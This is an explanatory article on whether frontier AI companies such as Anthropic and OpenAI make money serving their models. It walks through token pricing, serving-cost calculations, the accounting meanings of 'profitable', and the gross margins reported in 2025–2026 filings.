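# Are frontier AI companies profitable to run, and how much of their revenue is experimental spending?

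## How an AI company earns and spends money

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and sell some of the most capable AI models available. Google can pay for its models out of an older, very profitable business. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on what customers pay for AI and on investors, who have put in large sums expecting later profit. Commentators have disagreed for several years about whether these companies' day-to-day business makes money, excluding what they spend on future models and data centres.

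The writer Ed Zitron argues in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* that every AI service charges users less than the computing behind it costs, and that the companies did this on purpose to get people hooked before raising prices. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) makes the narrower claim that companies lose money on complex queries.

Others blame the losses on the cost of building new models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company already made money on running its models. "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," he said, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). In another interview, quoted by Search Engine Journal, he said OpenAI planned to keep spending heavily on training while its income from running models grew to exceed that spending.

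Altman does not deny that OpenAI loses money, but he and Zitron disagree about whether the loss comes from the sales themselves or from work on the next model. Answering that question requires some terms from AI and accounting.

### What the companies sell

Training includes both the computation that produces a model and the experiments that lead up to it. Large numbers of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. The cost of training doesn't depend on how many people use the finished model.

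Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Its cost grows with use, because every answer occupies chips for some time. The chips and data-centre capacity that both activities need are usually called compute.

Companies measure use in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Companies set a price per million tokens, usually higher for text the model writes than for text it reads. If a company charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, a customer who sends a 3,000-word document (4,000 tokens) and gets back a 300-word summary (400 tokens) pays 1.6 cents for the reading and 0.8 cents for the writing, a total of 2.4 cents.

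If the customer asks the same model to fix a fault in a large program, the model may work as an agent, meaning software that carries out a task in many steps. It may read 60,000 tokens of code and notes at each of 30 steps, or 1.8 million tokens in total. The input alone would cost $7.20, ignoring the discounts that sellers commonly give for text a model has just read. The second job costs 300 times as much as the first.

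Customers buy in two main ways. With pay-per-use access, the customer's own software sends text to the model and the company bills for the tokens, so revenue and serving cost rise and fall together. With a subscription, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee and uses the model up to some limit, so revenue is steady but the cost depends on how much each subscriber uses it. Zitron argues that a gym can predict fairly well what its members will cost but an AI company cannot, since one subscriber asks an occasional question and another has the model rewrite a codebase. GitHub gave much the same reason when it moved its coding assistant, Copilot, from a fixed allowance of requests to billing by use in 2026.

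Zitron goes too far when he concludes from this that flat-fee AI subscriptions can never be profitable. They can be if light users outnumber heavy ones by enough, or if the usage limits are tight enough. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question. Companies also spend money serving the many people who use the models for free.

### The income statement

A company's income statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year, and starts with revenue, the value of what the company delivered in that time. Under the standard method, according to a guide from American Express, a company records revenue when it earns it and expenses when it incurs them, regardless of when cash changes hands. If a customer pays in January for a year of service, the company counts a twelfth of the payment as revenue each month. Some of an AI company's revenue may not last, because it comes from customers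 who are still trying out the product.

Cost of revenue is the spending a company attributes directly to delivering what it sold. For an AI company, this is mostly the compute used to serve its models, plus smaller items such as customer support. Revenue minus cost of revenue is gross profit, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the gross margin. Companies have some freedom in deciding which costs to include. OpenAI, for instance, has tracked an internal "compute margin" that, according to Fortune (2025), counts only the cost of running models for paying users. Leaving out the cost of serving free users makes the margin higher.

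Operating profit or loss is gross profit minus the costs that a company does not attribute to particular sales. These costs are research, sales and marketing, and administration. Research is generally the largest, and for an AI company it includes training compute and researchers' pay. Accounting rules normally count research as an expense in the year the company spends the money, although one can also think of a trained model as an investment.

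Many young companies also publish an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out costs of their choosing, usually pay in shares. Paying an engineer in shares uses no cash, but it costs the existing owners, who each then hold a smaller part of the company.

The last line is the net result, after interest, tax and changes in the value of certain financial instruments. Those changes can outweigh everything above them. AI companies have raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If a company carries such notes at their current value and its shares become more valuable, it has to record the increase as a loss, though it pays out no cash. Investors who hold the notes record a matching gain, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out. A company can therefore report a very large net loss because investors value it more highly than they did a year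 earlier. People who speak of "profit" generally mean the net figure, according to Morningstar's *Investing classroom*, but that figure is a poor guide to an AI company's business in a year of rising valuations.

### Cash, capital expenditure and commitments

The cash flow statement records money coming in and going out. A company can have positive operating cash flow in a year when it makes an operating loss, for example because it pays staff in shares or customers pay in advance.

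Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last several years, such as chips and buildings. The company pays for them at once but records the cost gradually on its income statement, as depreciation, over the years it uses them. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. An AI company that rents its chips has little capital expenditure and records the rent directly as cost of revenue or research. Two companies that use the same number of chips can therefore have quite different accounts if one owns its chips and the other rents them.

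A compute commitment is a signed promise to buy or lease compute in future years. The company owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but the cost stays off the income statement until the supplier delivers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a long lease may appear on the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, or only in a note further back. Customers have usually promised much less in return. In a November 2026 filing quoted in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic warned that its revenue depends mainly on usage and that "much of it is not subject to long-term contractual commitments". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) likewise contrasts the company's locked-in expenses with its far less certain sales.

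### An invented company

Orrin is an imaginary AI company that pays no interest or tax. Its only cost of revenue is the compute for serving its models. Half of its research budget goes to training compute and half to staff pay.

| Orrin, one year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Cost of revenue | −4 |
| Gross profit | 6 |
| Research | −6 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.5 |
| Administration | −0.5 |
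| Operating loss | −2 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −10 |
| Net loss | −12 |

Orrin's costs include $3 billion of pay in shares and $0.5 billion of depreciation on equipment it bought in earlier years, neither of which uses cash this year. Customers have also paid $0.5 billion in advance for service that Orrin will deliver next year. Adding these three amounts to the operating loss gives a positive operating cash flow of $2 billion. Orrin spends $1 billion on new equipment, which leaves free cash flow of $1 billion. The table does not include the $140 billion of compute that Orrin has agreed to buy over the next ten years under contracts it cannot cancel.

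Orrin's accounts show a gross margin of 60%, more cash coming in than going out and, with pay in shares added back, an adjusted operating profit of $1 billion. They also show a loss of $12 billion, so a chief executive who cites the first three figures and a critic who cites the loss are both quoting the accounts correctly.

### Three meanings of "profitable"

On average, Orrin has 60 cents left from every dollar of sales after covering the cost of the sale. Some heavy subscribers may still cost more than they pay.

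Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* explains that a company losing money on the typical customer goes bankrupt faster as it grows, while one making money on the typical customer can grow enough to cover large fixed costs. If Orrin's sales double and its costs other than serving stay the same, its gross profit rises to $12 billion and its $2 billion loss becomes a $4 billion profit. If serving had cost $12 billion instead of $4 billion, Orrin would have lost $10 billion this year, and doubling its sales would have raised the loss to $12 billion.

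The weak point is the assumption that other costs stay fixed. If Orrin doubles its spending on research, sales and administration along with its revenue, those costs come to $16 billion against a gross profit of $12 billion. Its loss also doubles, to $4 billion, despite its good gross margin. A commenter on the Obsolete article raised part of this objection, complaining that the article left out what companies spend on winning customers.

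Operating profit measures whether a business covers all its costs, and Orrin does not. Altman's argument about training would apply to Orrin, though. Without the $3 billion of training compute, it would have made $1 billion, at least until customers left for a rival's newer model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) adds a test that does not fit within a single year's accounts, which is whether a model earns back its own development cost before something better replaces it.

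Whether the committed capital earns a return depends on demand in later years, which this year's accounts do not show. Orrin's compute contracts come to $14 billion a year, twice the $7 billion it now spends on compute. With another $5 billion for research staff, sales and administration, it will need revenue of $19 billion a year to break even. If it fills the new capacity in the same proportions as today, $8 billion of compute will go to serving and bring in $20 billion, for a profit of $1 billion. If revenue stays at $10 billion, Orrin will lose $9 billion a year, much of it on idle chips.

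People often blur these questions by asking whether an AI company "covers its operating costs". An engineer may take that to mean the cost of operating the model, which for Orrin is the $4 billion of serving. An accountant may leave serving out. A teaching sheet by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, lists "operating expenses" after gross profit, which already has the cost of goods subtracted, and on that layout Orrin's come to $8 billion. Sevilla and colleagues calculate an operating margin that counts serving, staff and marketing but not research, which would put Orrin's costs at $6 billion. Someone who means everything except capital expenditure would say $12 billion, or $11.5 billion without depreciation. Zitron's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* also leaves out depreciation when it glosses a reported operating profit as "EBITDA profitability", since EBITDA excludes depreciation,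 interest and tax. Orrin's revenue of $10 billion covers its operating costs on the first three readings but not on the last two.

On 28 October 2026, two days after Anthropic published its share-sale prospectus, two writers who had read its finances closely disagreed about whether the company was profitable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) said it was, citing its cash flow and discounting its net loss as a revaluation of notes. In *Exit Liquidity*, Zitron (2026) called this a "stretched definition" of profitable. He also argued that the question was irrelevant, because obligations Anthropic could not cancel had made it a different company from the one whose results it was showing investors.

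## What it costs to answer a request

Zitron's claim that every AI service brings in less than its computing costs is open to a rough check, because the cost of serving a model comes from a short calculation. Take what a server costs per hour, divide it by the number of tokens the server can produce in an hour at full load, and divide the result by the share of that capacity in use:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens per hour at full load ÷ share of capacity in use

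A server that costs $24 an hour and can produce 36 million tokens an hour costs $0.67 per million tokens at full capacity. If customers use only 40% of that capacity, the cost rises to $1.67 per million, because the owner pays for the whole hour either way.

A realistic cost for a server with eight recent chips is $24 an hour. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of one with Nvidia's B300 chips, including power, cooling and maintenance, at $1.013 million, or about $23 an hour. For the A800, an older Nvidia chip, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates $0.79 an hour per chip, within a range of $0.51 to $0.99. Hourly cost depends heavily on how long the owner expects the chips to last. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) spreads the purchase price over two years, and a longer period would lower every cost per token roughly in proportion. All of these are costs to an owner,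 and a company that rents its chips also pays the owner's profit.

The share of capacity in use can matter more than the price of the hardware. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on Nvidia H100 chips at 1 to 200 requests a second. One, Mixtral 8x7B, cost $15.25 per million tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. At the lower rate, the two chips produced about 256 tokens a second, or 0.92 million an hour, and the hardware cost $13.96 an hour. Patil points out that $15.25 was more than Anthropic's price for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model. Monitoring software may show a chip as busy when it is working on a single request, so the share in the formula has to be the share of maximum output.

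### What moves the cost

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many users. Serving systems therefore process many requests together, which is called batching. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, a single eight-chip server running DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from China, can serve about sixteen users at 17 tokens a second each, at a cost of about $21 per million tokens. A cluster of 96 chips can spread the model out and process far larger batches, which cuts the cost to $0.26. A company with few customers can't fill such a cluster, so large sellers can serve tokens at lower cost.

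Larger batches also make each user wait longer, and sellers charge extra for faster responses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode, up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the normal price. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has an "ultrafast" mode at three times the standard price, rising to six times in March 2027, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

Input costs less than output because a model can read a whole prompt in one parallel pass but writes one token at a time. Sellers still choose how much more to charge for output. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst's note for the financial-data company PitchBook, is therefore only partly right to attribute the price difference to physics and not to a choice about margins. In July OpenAI charged six times as much for output as for input on the two models he compared, and by late September it charged five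 times as much on its newer ones.

A model can also keep the results of reading a text and reuse them, which is called caching. Agents gain most from this because they reread nearly the same material at every step. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, built a test called AgentX from 393 recorded sessions of Anthropic's coding tool. The median request in the test has 142,016 tokens to read and 444 to write, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that over 95% of the input in such work can come from the cache.

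The agent that repaired a program in the previous section read 1.8 million tokens, which costs $7.20 at $4 per million, the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists $0.20 per million for text read from the cache and $5 per million for text stored there. If 95% of the input is read from the cache and the rest is stored there, the total is $0.79.

But caching takes up scarce memory. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for 384 simulated agents at once on a B300 server, 91% of the input was already in the chips' own memory. On a B200 server, whose chips have a third less memory, only 73% was, even with only 196 agents, and nearly 20% more had to come from slower memory.

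Smaller models need fewer resources to answer a request. OpenAI's prices in late September 2026 ranged from $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna to $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Patil's results suggest that cost depends more on how many parameters a model uses for each token than on its total size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token.

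Newer chips cost more per hour but usually less per token. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate that Nvidia's Rubin costs its owner $3.57 per chip-hour, against $1.84 for the older GB200. Using measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave on an engineering sample, they find that Rubin's cost per token is about 1.5 times lower at ordinary speeds and three times lower when each user gets 200 tokens a second. Software also affects the cost per token. DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips when it came out, but AMD's engineers made it run more than 100 times faster within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis.

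Finally, a seller needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and then needs other work to run on them at night. Anthropic and OpenAI sell "batch" processing at half price to customers who can wait. In November OpenAI added discounts of 30% and 40% for work that can take up to two or eight hours, according to TrustList. If discounted jobs raise the use of the $24 server from 40% to 80%, its cost per million tokens falls from $1.67 to $0.83.

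### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its serving costs in March 2025. Over 24 hours at the end of February, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each. Assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it calculated a cost of $87,072 for the day. If it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, for a profit of 545% of the cost, or a gross margin of 84.5%.

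DeepSeek called the revenue theoretical and said the real figure was substantially lower, because V3 cost customers less than R1, the website and app were free, and prices dropped at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) bases its sceptical case on these caveats. They show that 545% was not DeepSeek's actual profit margin, but real revenue could have been 84% below the theoretical figure and still covered the cost of the chips.

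At night DeepSeek moved servers from answering requests to research and training, and its cost figure leaves out those hours. If the company had charged its peak of 278 servers to the service all day, the cost would have been $106,752, or 23% more. The figure also excludes staff and the cost of developing the models.

Outside engineers soon came close to DeepSeek's speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) reported a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens when running the model on 96 H100 chips, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. The $0.26 above is based on the same speed per chip but a higher assumed hourly cost.

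These figures are out of date because both the models and the requests have grown. They are still evidence that a company could sell a large model well below American prices and cover the cost of its chips.

### Benchmarks from 2026

SemiAnalysis runs open-weight models on many kinds of chip and converts the speeds into costs, using its estimates of what large cloud companies pay to own the hardware. Its *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.41 per million tokens on B300 chips, $2.10 on Nvidia's GB300 system and $5.92 on the older GB200 system, for requests with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, when each user receives 200 tokens a second. Ordinary service should cost less because it is slower. In July, Ibarra and colleagues described 150 tokens a second as about 50% faster than the fast modes of frontier models.

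Agent traffic is much cheaper per token because so much of it is read from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, from the autumn, puts the cost of running GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, at about $0.03 per million tokens on three chips, at 100 tokens a second per user. On one of them, the B200, the cost had fallen by 53% since the start of October. A cost this low makes sense only if the token count includes everything the model reads, including cached text.

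Both benchmarks keep the machines busy, so they measure what a well-run service could achieve under good conditions. A real service has hours when demand is low.

### List prices and closed models

The largest American sellers charged the following prices, in dollars per million tokens. The July figures come from Rolfes, and Google and xAI have since released newer models.

| Model | Date | Input | Cached input | Output |
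|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Nov 2026 | 8 | 0.20 | 40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Nov 2026 | 8 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Oct 2026 | 4 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | Oct 2026 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | Sept 2026 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Sept 2026 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | July 2026 | 2 | – | 12 |
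| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 2026 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 2026 | 1.25 | – | 4.25 |

Assuming that 95% of its input comes from the cache, the median request in AgentX costs an Opus 5.5 customer about 7 cents, or $0.50 per million tokens of all kinds. With full servers, Opus 5.5 would have to be nearly 17 times as expensive to run as GLM 5.3 before Anthropic lost money on such a request. With servers at 40% of capacity, it would have to be nearly seven times as expensive, which is possible but would be surprising.

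People outside Anthropic can't do better than this kind of bound, because the company does not publish how many parameters Opus 5.5 has or how many it uses at a time. Outsiders also don't know Anthropic's batch sizes, how much of its capacity is idle, or what its largest customers pay after negotiated discounts. Quilici and colleagues believe Anthropic's biggest models are about the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so they use it as a stand-in.

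Rolfes estimates that serving a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens, which would mean a gross margin of about 70% at a price of $25 and a loss at any price below $6. His estimate is plausible for the expensive models, but he applies the same $7 midpoint to every model from Meta's cheapest to Anthropic's largest, which can't be right. At $7, OpenAI would lose $6.50 on every million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna, and it is far more likely that Luna is a small model that costs less to serve. He also compares costs with the output price alone, although output makes up only about an eighth of the customer's bill in the AgentX request above.

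### When serving loses money

A company can earn a healthy margin on pay-per-use sales and still lose money elsewhere, most clearly on free users, who pay no fee. Rolfes puts OpenAI's weekly users at about 900 million. If each asked ten short questions a week, with 1,000 tokens to read and 400 to write per question, that usage would be worth $2.8 billion a year at GPT-6 Sol's list price and $140 million at GPT-6 Luna's. The actual cost to OpenAI would be lower if its prices include a margin. The cost of serving free users therefore depends heavily on which model the company gives them. A company can cut that cost quickly by switching them to a cheaper model, at some risk of losing them to a rival.

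Zitron makes a good point about unpredictable users on flat subscriptions. The program repair costs about $1.06 at Opus 5.5's list prices with caching, if the agent writes 444 tokens at each of its 30 steps. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and runs ten such repairs on each of 20 working days uses $212 worth of tokens. If serving costs 30% of the list price, roughly what Rolfes estimates for Opus, the seller spends $64 and loses $44. A subscriber who asks for three of the 2.4-cent summaries each working day costs the seller 43 cents a month, and three such subscribers more than cover that loss.

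Outsiders don't know how many subscribers of each kind the companies have, but they do know that sellers are moving away from plans without limits. GitHub has switched to billing by use, and OpenAI now lists per-token rates for ChatGPT in place of earlier rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised that both models finish hard tasks with fewer output tokens, so customers get more done "within your usage limits".

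Long agent tasks turn subscribers into heavy users. An agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to NVIDIA, which gains from the growth because it sells the chips. When customers pay by the token, longer tasks bring in more revenue, so Axios' claim that companies lose money on complex queries fits flat plans much better than pay-per-use. Very long requests may be an exception, because the model has to hold the whole conversation in scarce memory while it writes. When a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra and charges 50% more for output. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for 900,000 tokens as for 9,000, so it may earn less on the longest requests.

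The remaining danger is a price war. Rolfes argues that Meta already sells Muse Spark near or below cost, which it can afford because it makes its money from advertising, and that borrowed money pays for the rest of the discounting. His evidence for actual losses is the $7 estimate, so it is weak for small models. He expected the expensive sellers to hold their prices because failures cost customers more than tokens do. If each failed attempt wastes $17 of a worker's time, a model that costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time finishes a job for $2.56 on average, while one that costs 13 cents and succeeds 75% of the time finishes it for $5.83.

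Rolfes wrote that a cut of 15% or more in flagship prices by the end of August would prove him wrong and mean a price war. Companies had made cuts that large by the autumn, whether or not they met his deadline. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $30 per million output tokens in July to a promotional $20 in September.

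This competition doesn't show that anyone is selling at a loss. Rolfes himself estimates that each generation of hardware cuts serving costs by half to two-thirds, far more than 20%. Prices can also go up. DeepSeek raised its prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times in late summer 2026, and demand held, according to Sacra.

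## What gross margin includes and leaves out

The accounts in Anthropic's prospectus are a much better guide to serving costs than list prices. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). That leaves $13.9 billion, a gross margin of 85%.

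Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure of every kind over the same six months. If it had counted all of that as cost of sales, its margin would have been 45%.

| Anthropic, $ billion | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.163 | 16.286 |
| Cost of revenue | about 1.0 | 2.4 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.334 | 8.945 |
| Margin after cost of revenue | about 12% | 85% |
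| Margin after all compute | −101% | 45% |

The 2025 cost of revenue follows from Kahn's report that it rose 135% in a year.

If the whole $2.4 billion was compute for answering customers' requests, the other $6.5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the compute bill, presumably went mostly to research, including training. If some of the $2.4 billion went to support staff or payment fees, then even less of the compute bill was for answering requests.

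Kahn gives a higher figure for research, $9.7 billion, and describes it as computing and infrastructure costs. That can't be right, because it is more than the whole compute bill. It is most likely Anthropic's entire research expense, including pay, and the totals fit this reading. Anthropic's revenue and small operating loss imply total costs of $17.0 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for cost of revenue and $9.7 billion for research would leave $4.9 billion for sales, marketing and administration. Research would then consist of roughly $6.5 billion of compute and $3.2 billion of pay and other costs.

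### Deciding what counts as serving

A company that runs customers' requests and its own experiments on the same chips has to divide the cost between the two uses. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the company itself decides which category a cost falls into.

One choice in calculating gross margin is whether to include the cost of chips during hours when they aren't serving customers. Counting the night hours that DeepSeek used for research would have raised its serving cost by 23%. If Anthropic also leaves such hours out and its demand varies as much over the day, counting them would raise its cost of revenue to about $2.95 billion and lower its gross margin to 82%.

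A company could count the cost of answering free users as cost of revenue, because it is the same work on the same machines as answering paying users, or as sales and marketing, because a free service is a way to find paying customers. The choice doesn't change the total compute bill, but it can change the gross margin a good deal.

Sales through other companies' clouds raise a similar problem. In June, Rolfes (2026) wrote in *Anthropic* that the company counts everything the end customer pays as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and serving costs $15. Anthropic's gross margin is 85% if it counts the $20 as a sales and marketing expense and 65% if it counts it as a cost of revenue, even though the payments are the same.

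### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic also publishes the ratio of its revenue to all its compute and infrastructure expense, which doesn't depend on how it splits up that expense. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. The other rows below come from totals in the press reports. Those reports give no compute total for the last quarter of 2025, so it has no row.

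| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

The ratio measures how far sales cover Anthropic's total compute spending, including training. Sacra warns that it does not establish a gross margin. The ratio would fall if Anthropic trained a larger model, even if each request cost the same to answer, and rise if Anthropic put off a training run. It also leaves out staff costs.

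Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, gives the same information as compute spending per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $2.51 at the start of 2025, 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third.

Rolfes had treated this spending as the cost of revenue, so he expected a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. By his measure, the margin was 52%. He doubted that the improvement would last, because Anthropic had just begun renting a large data centre from SpaceX at a discount and would pay the full $1.25 billion a month from July. He proposed using the third quarter to test whether it would. Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell by 23 cents between the first and second quarters, then rose by 10 cents in the third.

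Anthropic said its margin fell that quarter mainly because it used $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. Had the ratio stayed at 2.08, its third-quarter bill would have been $8.15 billion, $1.7 billion less than it was. The higher price of short-term compute would explain that whole difference if it was about 50% above the price of ordinary capacity. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back raises the ratio only to 1.78, so the cuts account for about a sixth of the decline.

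Slower revenue growth made the cost of the extra capacity harder to cover. According to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, while the compute bill rose by 77%.

### OpenAI's lower margin

OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion and its cost of revenue, mainly serving, was $3.5 billion. These figures come from *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article on documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders and The Information reported. The gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier, and 龙 takes the rise as a sign that OpenAI's cost per unit of service falls as it grows.

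OpenAI's audited accounts make the trend less clear. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports revenue of $3.7 billion and cost of revenue of $2.65 billion for 2024, a margin of 28%. For 2025, revenue was $13.07 billion and cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, a margin of 43%. If the two sets of documents use the same definitions, OpenAI's margin rose sharply during 2025 and then slipped.

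Zitron also found how OpenAI divided its payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, among the lines of its income statement.

| OpenAI, 2025 | Total ($ billion) | Of which to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |
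| All costs | 33.98 | 17.21 | 51% |

Zitron thinks the research charge is most likely the cost of training. If so, OpenAI accounts for compute much as Anthropic does, counting about a third of its Microsoft bill as a cost of sales and most of the rest as research. OpenAI earned 76 cents in revenue for each dollar it paid Microsoft in 2025, and Anthropic earned 58 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the first nine months of that year. Neither company's revenue covered its compute bill in 2025, but by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's covered its bill twice over.

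These figures don't show where OpenAI books the cost of its free users, but if it counts that cost as marketing, the free service on Microsoft's machines can't have cost more than $527 million in 2025. Answering ten short questions a week for 900 million people would be worth about $140 million a year at the prices of OpenAI's cheapest 2026 model and $2.8 billion at those of a larger one. So the marketing line could cover a free service that runs on small models, but probably not one that runs on large models. OpenAI's separate "compute margin" for paying users is weak evidence that its ordinary gross margin counts at least some free users.

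How OpenAI books the cost of serving free users matters a good deal at its size. Suppose that cost was $500 million in the first quarter of 2026. If the $3.5 billion cost of revenue includes it, the margin on paying customers alone was 47%. If not, the margin including free users was 30%.

Free users probably don't explain the whole gap between OpenAI's gross margin and Anthropic's. For OpenAI to reach an 85% margin that quarter, its cost of revenue would have had to be under $0.9 billion, so free users would have to account for $2.6 billion of its actual cost. That is more than $10 billion a year, nearly four times what the free questions would cost at the larger model's list price. Either free users ask for far more than ten short questions a week, or OpenAI also earns less on its paying customers than Anthropic does or counts more kinds of cost.

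### From 40% to 85%

*Private Company Research Note*, an unsigned profile of Anthropic, uses press reports to put the company's 2025 gross margin at 40% and its training spending at $4.1 billion. It would be a weak source on its own, but its figures are consistent with the prospectus. A 40% margin on 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion implies a cost of revenue of about $2.75 billion, and adding training brings compute spending to about $6.85 billion. According to the prospectus, Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025. That leaves about $2.5 billion for the fourth quarter, which is between the $2.05 billion spent in the third quarter and the $3.39 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026.

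Other estimates show a rise at about the same time. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's margin on serving rose from 38% to over 70% while its run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) grew from $9 billion to $44 billion, according to a May investment memo by Galileo Research (2026).

Gross margin could rise like this if Anthropic had begun to count more of its compute as research. The share of compute counted in cost of revenue did fall, from about 40% in 2025 to 27% in the first half of 2026. If it had stayed at 40%, cost of revenue would have been $3.6 billion and the gross margin 78%. Reclassification therefore explains at most 7 points of the 45-point rise, and surely less, since some of the shift came from training larger models.

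Relabelling even more of the compute could not explain all of the rise either. If all compute is counted as a cost of serving, the margin for the first half of 2026 is 45%, still higher than the 40% Anthropic reportedly had in 2025 with training left out.

The rest of the increase has to come from more revenue per dollar spent on serving, which rose about fourfold, from $1.67 in 2025 to $6.79 in the first half of 2026. Greater efficiency could explain this without higher prices. Raising the share of capacity in use from 40% to 80% halves the cost per token, and Rolfes estimates in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* that a new generation of chips cuts it by half to two-thirds. Together, those changes would let each dollar serve four to six times as many tokens. That would be a lot to achieve in a year, but Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that the company may well have filled machines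 that had been partly idle.

High prices probably helped keep the margin up. According to a summary by the economist Brad DeLong, SemiAnalysis argues that chips and power will be scarce until at least 2027 and that open-weight models are still noticeably worse at serious knowledge work. Companies with the best models can therefore base their prices on what the work is worth to the customer, without competition pushing prices down towards cost. If so, part of the 85% depends on scarcity and would shrink if supply caught up. Working out how much of the gain came from efficiency and how much from price would require knowing how many tokens Anthropic served in each period.

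### Does serving pay?

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treats the figure as an answer to people who thought AI companies sold at a loss. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, reads the accounts similarly. He argues that a business that needs this much capital ought to be going public with big losses, and that Anthropic's operating margin turned positive in the spring only because revenue had outgrown spending. He jokes that this was a mistake, because the company meant to grow faster.

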